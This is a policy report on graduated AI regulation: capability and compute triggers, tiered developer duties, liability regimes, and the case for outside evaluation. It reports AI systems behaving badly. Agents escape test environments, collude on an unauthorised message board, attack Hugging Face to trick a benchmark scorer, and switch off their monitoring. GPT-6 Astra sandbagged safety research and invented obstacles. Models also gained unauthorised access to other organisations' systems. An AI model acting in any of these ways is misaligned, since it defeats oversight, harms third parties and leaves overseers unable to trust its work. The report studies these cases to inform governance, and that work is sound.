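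The 13-fold figure does show that an ability only well-funded users can afford today may soon be cheap. A regulator who puts a model at a low level because misusing it would be expensive should expect that reason to stop applying, though how soon depends on the task. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

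### Pretraining loss as an alternative

OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a trigger based on pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. Each company would commit not to pass a given level of loss until it had reached a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Better data and algorithms reduce loss just as more compute does, so an efficient developer could not avoid the trigger by using less compute. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone.

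In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so a developer could keep to the limit and add dangerous abilities afterwards. Outsiders would also need a way to reproduce the figures, but OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, which other companies cannot use to test their models. A common rule would need a shared set of text that no developer had trained on, and someone outside the companies to keep it secret.

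### Capability is not the same as risk

A model may answer expert questions about viruses correctly and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet without language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

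Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

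Four people with language models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In cell culture, 68.8% of the models' users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference also fell just short of significance. The models' users also got further through the steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the data across tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

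The trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues chose its size expecting 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The work was also easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. But participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and more skilled users might have got more out of them.

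The result might be different with later models, most plausibly for assembling DNA. Participants struggled with this task because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. A better model could avoid these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues point to newer systems specialised in biology that make fewer of them. Better advice may help less with manual skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, although models that can follow live video might help there too. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

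The trial shows how much the choice of trigger can matter. By mid-2025, leading models were outperforming experts on some written biology tests, so a trigger based on those scores would have placed them at a high level, while one that required proof that they substantially helped novices in the laboratory would not. Written tests are quick but may overstate the danger. Laboratory trials come closer to measuring it, but an eight-week trial with 153 people is too slow to run for every new model. A regulator could use test scores to assign a provisional level and save trials for deciding whether to lower it.

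Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only part of the risk. The rest depends on who wants to cause harm, what they can buy, and whether the developer's safeguards stop them. Those safeguards should affect which duties still apply, but they are a poor reason to exempt a model from the scheme, because someone must keep checking that they work.

### Revenue and relative position

Revenue is easy to audit but, like other measures of company size, is a weak indicator of danger. The California report advises against such measures for frontier AI, citing DeepSeek as a small but influential developer. Size measures can also cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A new laboratory may have no revenue at all in the year it trains its most dangerous model. Revenue is more useful for deciding how much a developer can afford, for example whether it should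 pay for its own outside tests or receive public help with the cost.

The number of users may be a better commercial measure when the concern is widespread dependence on one model. But developers of open-weight models often cannot count their users.

A relative trigger would apply the heaviest duties to the leading model and its close rivals. Nobody would have to revise a numerical threshold every year, and regulators could concentrate on the models most likely to have abilities that no one has seen before. Which models the rule covered would depend partly on how the law defined "close". In building the price index described above, Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. This barely changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the measured distances between them, which substantially changed the estimated rate at which prices fell. A rule covering the top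 three models would therefore be more reliable than one covering every model within a set distance of the leader.

How a model ranks against its competitors is a poor guide to dangers that are already understood. A model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one, and it may become cheaper and easier to obtain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A purely relative rule could therefore relax the duties on models with a given capability at about the time that capability reached home computers. An absolute capability threshold avoids this problem, and a scheme could use both relative and absolute thresholds.

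### Three hard cases

The proposals combine triggers differently, which matters for small models. The California report would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve closer attention. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would instead treat compute as a floor and assign each model the highest level that any measure indicated. A large training run could be enough to place a model at a high level, and a model trained with little compute would still move up if tests showed dangerous abilities.

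A small company might distil a strong model into one that used a hundredth of the training compute. A compute filter would miss the new model. The company's revenue would be low, and the model might trail the frontier by enough to escape a relative trigger. A capability test would reveal the danger if someone ran one. The law could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but the company may not know how much the teacher used and has a reason to hide which teacher it copied. A more practical rule would require all but the smallest developers to run a few inexpensive tests, and any model with surprisingly high scores would be examined more thoroughly. Developers of many harmless models would have to do some extra work, but the rule would not rely on compute. Once a model was public, outsiders could also repeat the tests, which would be easier than reconstructing its training.

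An open-weight model can become more dangerous after its developer releases it. MAIAM cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. A modification that small would not set off a compute or revenue trigger. Removing safety training mostly exposes abilities the model already had, which the original developer can find by testing the model without its safeguards. New abilities, such as those gained by fine-tuning on specialised biology data, are harder to anticipate. Testers could attempt such fine-tuning before release and grade the model on the most dangerous version they produce. But they could not try every combination of data and tools that people might later add, so an open-weight model should have to pass with a wider margin than one that stays on the developer's servers. Someone who adds a substantial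 new danger should also acquire duties, though authorities can enforce these only against people they can find.

A powerful model that its developer uses only internally has no customers to count and may earn nothing, and outsiders cannot rank it if they have never tested it. Even during an 11-week examination of Anthropic's research, METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The risk also depends on what the company lets the model do. MAIAM proposes a scale of autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is itself deployed. An internal coding agent could have permissions near the top of that scale that no outside customer would receive.

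Compute is the most useful trigger in this last case, because the developer knows the figure before the model exists and a data-centre operator may be able to confirm it. A law could require notice before a large training run and an assessment before internal use begins, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The law would also have to count later training, or a developer could report a model once, add months of reinforcement learning, and use a far more capable system under the original assessment.

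## What developers would owe at each level, including liability

A model's level matters only because it determines the developer's duties. Proposals for governing frontier AI draw on about eight duties, from publishing documents to shutting a model down. The table ranks them by how much control the developer gives up over its own decisions.

| Duty | What it prevents | Main cost to the developer |
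|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a safety framework | Secret safety rules that the company can quietly drop | Staff time, and promises that opponents can quote in court |
| 2. Report incidents | Other companies repeating a mistake; authorities hearing of a failure from its victims | Bad publicity, and evidence for lawsuits |
| 3. Secure the model | Theft of the weights; agents escaping from a test environment | Slower research, because fewer people and machines can reach the model |
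| 4. Test before release | Releasing a dangerous ability unnoticed | Specialist staff, computing time and delay |
| 5. Submit to outside examination | The company misjudging or hiding its own results | Staff time, and showing trade secrets to outsiders |
| 6. Limit internal deployment | Damage by agents with wide permissions before any release | Less help from the company's best model in its own research |
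| 7. Obtain approval | Going ahead while serious doubts remain | A delay of uncertain length, and possibly a refusal |
| 8. Stop when ordered | Continuing after a danger has appeared | Lost revenue, stranded customers and wasted training |

The order is approximate, because protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service could cost more than an outside examination, and a stop order that lasts an afternoon could cost less than either. Time is easier to estimate than money. METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and the American voluntary testing scheme gives the government up to 30 days with a model. A 30-day wait would burden a company that releases a model every two months far more than one that releases a model once a year.

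A developer can also meet the lighter duties on paper without becoming any safer. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw this warning from Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance hid risks that people preferred not to discuss. They want AI developers to record how and why they traded risk against other goals, along with any unexpected abilities that appear during training. They argue that these records also help the developer, because a company that can prove it took care faces less legal uncertainty. They support this argument only with comparisons to other industries, give no cost figures, and concede that documentation may slow development at first.

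### One developer and three models

Suppose a company called Alder trains three models under a law with three levels and keeps them all on its own servers. The first takes 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. It writes routine code and explains textbook biology. Alder assigns this model's level itself, using the compute figure and a few inexpensive tests. The company must publish a framework, report incidents and secure the weights. The regulator may ask for the test results later but makes no decision about the model.

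The next model takes ten times as much compute to train. Alder gives notice before training, and the regulator provisionally places the model at the middle level. Tests with the safeguards off suggest that the model could guide a novice through laboratory work with a known pathogen, which confirms the level. Alder must now test before release and submit to outside examination. A third-party evaluator repeats the tests and finds that Alder's filters miss one dangerous request in 50, so Alder improves them. Alder still decides whether to release the model, but the evaluator decides what goes into its report, and the regulator settles any dispute about the level.

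Alder's last model uses ten times as much compute as the one before. It can find unknown flaws in software and run experiments on its successor. All eight duties apply. Alder wants 500 internal agents to start work on the day training ends. The regulator approves internal use only on isolated machines, with the evaluator reading the activity logs, and postpones its decision on release. Six weeks later the logs show agents switching off their monitoring, and the regulator orders Alder to stop until it understands why. Alder might have stopped anyway under its own framework, but its managers would have had to decide that while competitors caught up.

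A legislature might reasonably give the regulator an emergency power to stop a model at any level, since even Alder's first model could prove more dangerous than the tests suggested. At the top level, Alder would also have to prepare for such an order. It would need a way to shut down every running copy and someone on duty with the authority to do so, and it would have to warn customers that a shutdown might happen.

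### Duties before harm and liability after it

A regulator can enforce a developer's duties before anyone suffers harm, while liability to pay compensation normally begins when an injured person sues and a court decides who pays. The regulator could fine a developer for hiding a test result even if nothing went wrong, but nobody would have a loss to recover. If a developer's model caused a blackout, the victims might win compensation even though the developer had met every duty.

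In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test of reasonable care as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that for $5 million Alder could remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that agents escape during testing. If an escape by the first model would do $100 million of damage, the precaution is worth $100,000, and Alder can reasonably decline. If an escape by the third would do $20 billion of damage, the precaution is worth $20 million, and declining is negligent.

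Negligence is thus already graded to some extent, but nobody knows P for a new kind of model, and a court may rule years after Alder had to decide. A statute could make the standard clearer by treating any breach of a level's duties as negligence. It could also reverse the burden of proof at higher levels, so that Alder would have to show that it took care. The European Union considered a milder version in its AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume a breach of duty by those that refused.

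Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Victims still have to prove causation, but they don't have to reconstruct the company's internal decisions. The developer also has a reason to look for precautions that no judge would have thought of. But a careful developer pays as much as a careless one for the same accident, and it may withhold a useful model if it would bear all the losses while others got most of the benefits. A graded scheme could keep strict liability for the top level or for particular harms. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

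Neither rule works fully when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $20 billion. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is $2 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $10 million a year would benefit the public but lose the developer money. Insurance may not close the gap. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

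The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the US nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available, which made prompt compensation more certain but left the possible damage as large as before. Kierans and colleagues propose a similar cap for AI developers that earn a federal safety certificate. The cap would give developers a strong reason to seek certification. It would also weaken their incentive to prevent harms larger than the cap, so certification would have to rest on more than a company's own assurances.

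A legal duty to prevent harm fills part of the gap because authorities can enforce it before any harm occurs. Under British workplace law, for example, an employer can break the law by leaving a machine unguarded, even if nobody has been hurt. A British proposal would create a duty to prevent harm from AI. It could require more at each level, from basic tests for Alder's first model to constant monitoring and a working shutdown procedure for its third. If the duty were too vague, developers wouldn't know what it required, and many would respond by producing documents.

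Claimants can combine theories of liability. Florida's suit over ChatGPT includes claims of negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state's attorney general also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Personal liability could be a higher step in a graduated scheme, since an executive may fear it more than a fine the company can easily afford.

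### When voluntary standards become evidence

In 1932 an American court found a tugboat unfit because it had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at stake. The case established that a whole industry can be careless, and Kierans and colleagues apply it to AI. NIST's voluntary guidance on generative AI suggests that organisations "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and frontier developers have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and committed to safety standards. A court could therefore decide that a reasonable developer would have such a plan, even if most developers had none.

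This is a good reason to take voluntary standards seriously, but the paper goes too far when it concludes that a company without a plan would be liable for any damage that followed. A victim would still have to show that the plan would have prevented the harm. NIST also lets organisations apply its framework to suit their needs, which a company could cite in its defence. The paper's evidence that many companies had no such plan dates from 2024, and METR has since found conditions for halting development in most of the published frameworks.

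A written condition can weaken a company's legal position, because a claimant can quote it and show that the company ignored it. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague promises. This might help explain why most of the changes Zhu traced in company frameworks weakened or removed a commitment, although Zhu's figures cannot establish the motive. Vague promises offer only limited protection, because a court can require more care than anyone in the industry has promised, as the tugboat case shows. They would offer even less if a law prescribed what every framework must contain.

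### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing how far general law applies to AI developers. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which is interference with rights a community shares. Public nuisance resembles a duty to prevent harm because a court can order a company to remove a continuing danger.

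California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had strict controls. His objection that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing is weaker, because removing them is a normal part of testing. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI failed to contain and monitor the models while their safeguards were off.

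The state also accuses OpenAI of concealment. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, which could matter more than any penalties. He also wants repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting one violation per misled customer would produce a far larger figure.

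*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. If other laboratories do have the same problem, that is a reason for rules that cover them all, but it is a poor defence under the reasoning of the tugboat case.

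The suit was still at the complaint stage when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered it on 23 November, so the allegations remain unproven. OpenAI may also question whether a court should decide such matters. In an unrelated case, it argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's account in Scientific American, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. A judge writing containment rules for one company would have little technical help, and the rules would bind only that company. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits are trying to reach more companies by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. A statute with graded duties would give judges a standard to apply.

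### India's graded liability

In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a committee appointed by the IT ministry recommends graded liability, but its criteria differ from the levels in a graduated scheme. Responsibility would be proportional to "the function performed, the level of risk anticipated", and how much due diligence the organisation undertook. Function separates developers from deployers and users. Anticipated risk is similar to the levels in a graduated scheme, and due diligence raises the central question of negligence.

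The committee sets no capability thresholds, and it generally wants India to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. A modest model that helps a bank decide on loans could therefore bring more responsibility than a frontier model that its developer uses only for research. The committee also doesn't explain how to combine the three factors, for instance when a careful developer supplies a model for a very risky use.

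The recommendation is not yet law. The committee thinks existing laws can deal with many of the risks, but it wants to amend the Information Technology Act of 2000, whose category of "intermediary" covers search engines and even cyber cafes. Intermediaries are immune from liability for other people's content if they do not select or modify it. The committee doubts that this immunity extends to many AI systems that generate content. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a government summary, still described the division of liability among developers, deployers and users as insufficiently clear.

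The committee also allows for honest mistakes. It notes a central bank panel's call for a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off errors in finance, and it proposes a national database that accepts incident reports without the threat of penalties. The database would remove one motive for the kind of concealment that California alleges. But if a report protected a company from every consequence, the company could repeat the same failure as long as it reported it each time. A narrower rule would protect the report itself but still punish companies for concealing a problem or failing to fix it.

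### Developers, deployers and modifiers

Harm often results from several parties' choices. Kierans and colleagues point out that even when a doctor has reviewed an AI system's output, an injured patient may be unable to show whether the doctor made a mistake or part of the system failed. Showing who was at fault is harder still when an agent acts without review. Records of who trained, changed, connected and supervised a system therefore help to decide who pays for harm as well as to prevent it.

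The World Internet Conference's proposal to divide responsibility by control works in simple cases. If Alder was careless with its filters, Alder is responsible. If a software company fine-tuned the model on virology data and switched off the filters, that company is a modifier and should take on a developer's duties for what it added. A hospital that connected the model to its drug pumps with no human check is a deployer and is responsible for that decision. Their shares of responsibility can overlap, and the joint and several liability in the Future of Life Institute's model bill would spare an injured patient from having to work out each party's share.

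Liability for misuse by outsiders is harder to assign. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues infer from this that AI companies should keep clear responsibility for misuse of their models. The inference is strongest when thieves copy poorly protected weights, or when users get past weak filters on the developer's own servers. It is weaker for open-weight models, because nuclear operators do not release their fuel to the public.

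Open-weight release also makes the duty to stop less effective. If Alder had published the weights of its third model, the regulator's stop order would have covered only Alder's own copies. Testing, outside examination and approval therefore have to happen before release. This is a reason to require approval for an open-weight release at a lower level of capability than for a hosted model.

Strict liability for everything that later happened to an open-weight model would make a university or small company liable for changes it could neither see nor prevent. It would also discourage releases that let outside researchers study how models work. Kierans and colleagues want to reward that openness while holding developers responsible if they release models with predictably risky capabilities. What counts as predictable could depend on tests. The developer would be liable for capabilities that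 appear when testers remove the safeguards or do some inexpensive fine-tuning, while a modifier would be liable for dangers that took substantial new data or training to create. If the modifier could not be found or could not pay, victims would go uncompensated unless the law provided a public fund or required developers to insure against such cases before release.

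## The case for outside scientific checks and the limits of testing

In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026), Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are the hardest for outsiders to verify. Developers hold most of the results from testing unreleased models and from experiments in containing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but nobody outside them could have discovered or reproduced the events, or checked the accounts.

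The argument for outside checks starts from this gap in knowledge. Developers hold the decisive evidence about their models, and they gain from favourable conclusions. Outsiders who get access find errors that insiders miss or omit, and those findings can change decisions. These last two claims need the most support, because outside checks would be a waste of time if outsiders found nothing new or nobody acted on what they found.

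In 2021, before today's frontier models, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues) proposed auditing developers and sharing reports of incidents, among other ways to verify whether developers deserved trust. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* later gave three reasons for third-party assessment: outsiders far outnumber any company's own testers, have more varied backgrounds, and are independent of the developer. Numbers and variety help most with released models, which thousands of people can try. Few outsiders see unreleased models or a company's internal records, so the case for outside assessment of these rests mainly on independence.

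### Evidence that only the developer holds

Anyone can query a released model or, if its weights are open, download it and study its parameters. Neither kind of access reveals what the developer's own agents have done, how often its monitoring has failed, or which behaviour was rewarded in training.

Even professional evaluators depend heavily on what the developer tells them. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests during ten working days of access.

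This reliance would matter less if evaluators could show readers what they had seen, but Anthropic's redactions to the 11-week examination largely prevented this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because competitors could use a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research to speed up their own. The redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

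### The developer's stake in the conclusion

The costs that can discourage a developer from looking for dangers can also bias its conclusions about what it finds. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) state the resulting objection in their title, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) extends the objection to the tests themselves, because benchmarks, simulated attacks and safety evaluations come from the same industry as the models and are subject to the same competitive pressures. An outside evaluator who uses the industry's benchmarks is therefore still partly exposed to this bias.

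A conflict of interest can distort a company's conclusions even when its staff are honest, because they have to decide which tests to run, how long to keep looking after a reassuring result, and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. METR found that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about what it showed overall. A company can choose the more convenient interpretation of such evidence in good faith.

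### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

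The three investigators reconstructed events by matching messages to the agents that had written and read them. They could not read that much text themselves, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search and summarise the transcripts, and then checked what they could by hand. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts to see how much was missing, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

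OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were working on a benchmark of hacking tasks, and its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks worked together to find ways to trick the automated scorer, which led to the attack. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, the most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked.

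This finding corrected the public account. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Hiding the solutions better would be a natural remedy for theft, but it would do little about agents that respond to an impossible task by attacking the scoring process.

The outsiders also got better evidence by pointing out that their data was incomplete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board, some of which were also in the first set.

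OpenAI might have reached the same conclusions alone, since its own investigation was still under way. The agreement also kept METR from examining some of the most important questions. Greenblatt (2026), who took part for Redwood Research, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement excluded whether safeguards had been effective, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The agreed scope also left out agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would need answers to most of these questions.

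Outside investigators also make mistakes. METR's AI assistants missed a large amount of data when drafting one chart, reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, had lied in its analysis. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

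### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from narrower kinds.

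Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

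A reviewer can consistently judge the risk low and find the evidence about a model's aims and safeguards inadequate, because a model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe is unlikely to cause one whatever its aims. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

The reviewers had read a private version of the report, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These examples came from Anthropic's own document, so its staff had not missed them. The case is therefore stronger evidence that insiders omit things than that they overlook them. The review was fairly light, since it relied on that one document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not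 change its conclusions.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, went deeper, drawing on extensive private data that Anthropic shared. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Under a graded law, this possible crossing could matter more than the agreement about risk, because crossing a threshold brings further duties even when nobody expects a catastrophe.

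### Bad news from inside the companies

Developers sometimes publish damaging findings about their own models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Employees had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then compared the model's performance on matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

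The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI published this result even though it made its model look unreliable and its monitors look weak, which counts against a cynical view of developers. The episode also suggests that insiders can more easily notice some problems. An employee who knows that a solution works can tell when a model drops it for no good reason, while an outsider with ten days of access might see only a model failing at a hard task.

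Anthropic has also volunteered alarming information. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, discusses direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production training run and an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

Disclosures like these show that a company can report against its own interest, but readers cannot tell from them how much it withholds. For example, an outsider without access to OpenAI's records could not check California's claim that the company disclosed only about a third of its losses of control.

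The prospect of an outside check can also improve insiders' own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some relevant transcripts. These revealed a fourth incident, from January, which METR had not found. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

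### Which decisions have changed

Outside criticism has had some effect on what companies publish. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In May, METR (2026) released an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

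Outsiders have also found faults in models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of such vulnerabilities.

Cotra notes that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. But the companies had disclosed many of those incidents themselves, so the slowdown is weak evidence of outside influence.

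No outside evaluator stopped a release in any of these examples. Revising a document costs a company little, and fixing a vulnerability before launch may save it money. There is therefore fairly good evidence that outside findings change decisions when the change is inexpensive, but not much evidence that they do when it is expensive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that even AISI's voluntary access to models before release has been under threat.

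### What a clean test result can establish

A test can show that a model is dangerous, for example if the model breaks into a real system during the test. But a test that finds no danger does not show that none exists, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions, given the model poor tools or run too few trials.

One of AISI's own tests illustrates the problem of too few trials. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Suppose each run independently had a 9-in-43 chance of going wrong. A tester who stopped after five runs would have had a probability of

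(34/43)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.31

of seeing nothing amiss, or almost one chance in three.

Rarer failures take far more runs to detect. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. After 300 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under that limit, a company's agents would fail nearly 10,000 times a day if they carried out a million tasks a day.

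Even this modest conclusion assumes that the test resembles real use. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) criticise American and European rules for assuming that benchmarks can validate AI safety much as crash tests verify car safety. Engineers can learn something about many crashes from one test because they understand how metal bends and how forces reach the passenger. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how a model that refuses one dangerous request will respond when the request is reworded, or how it will act when it has new tools.

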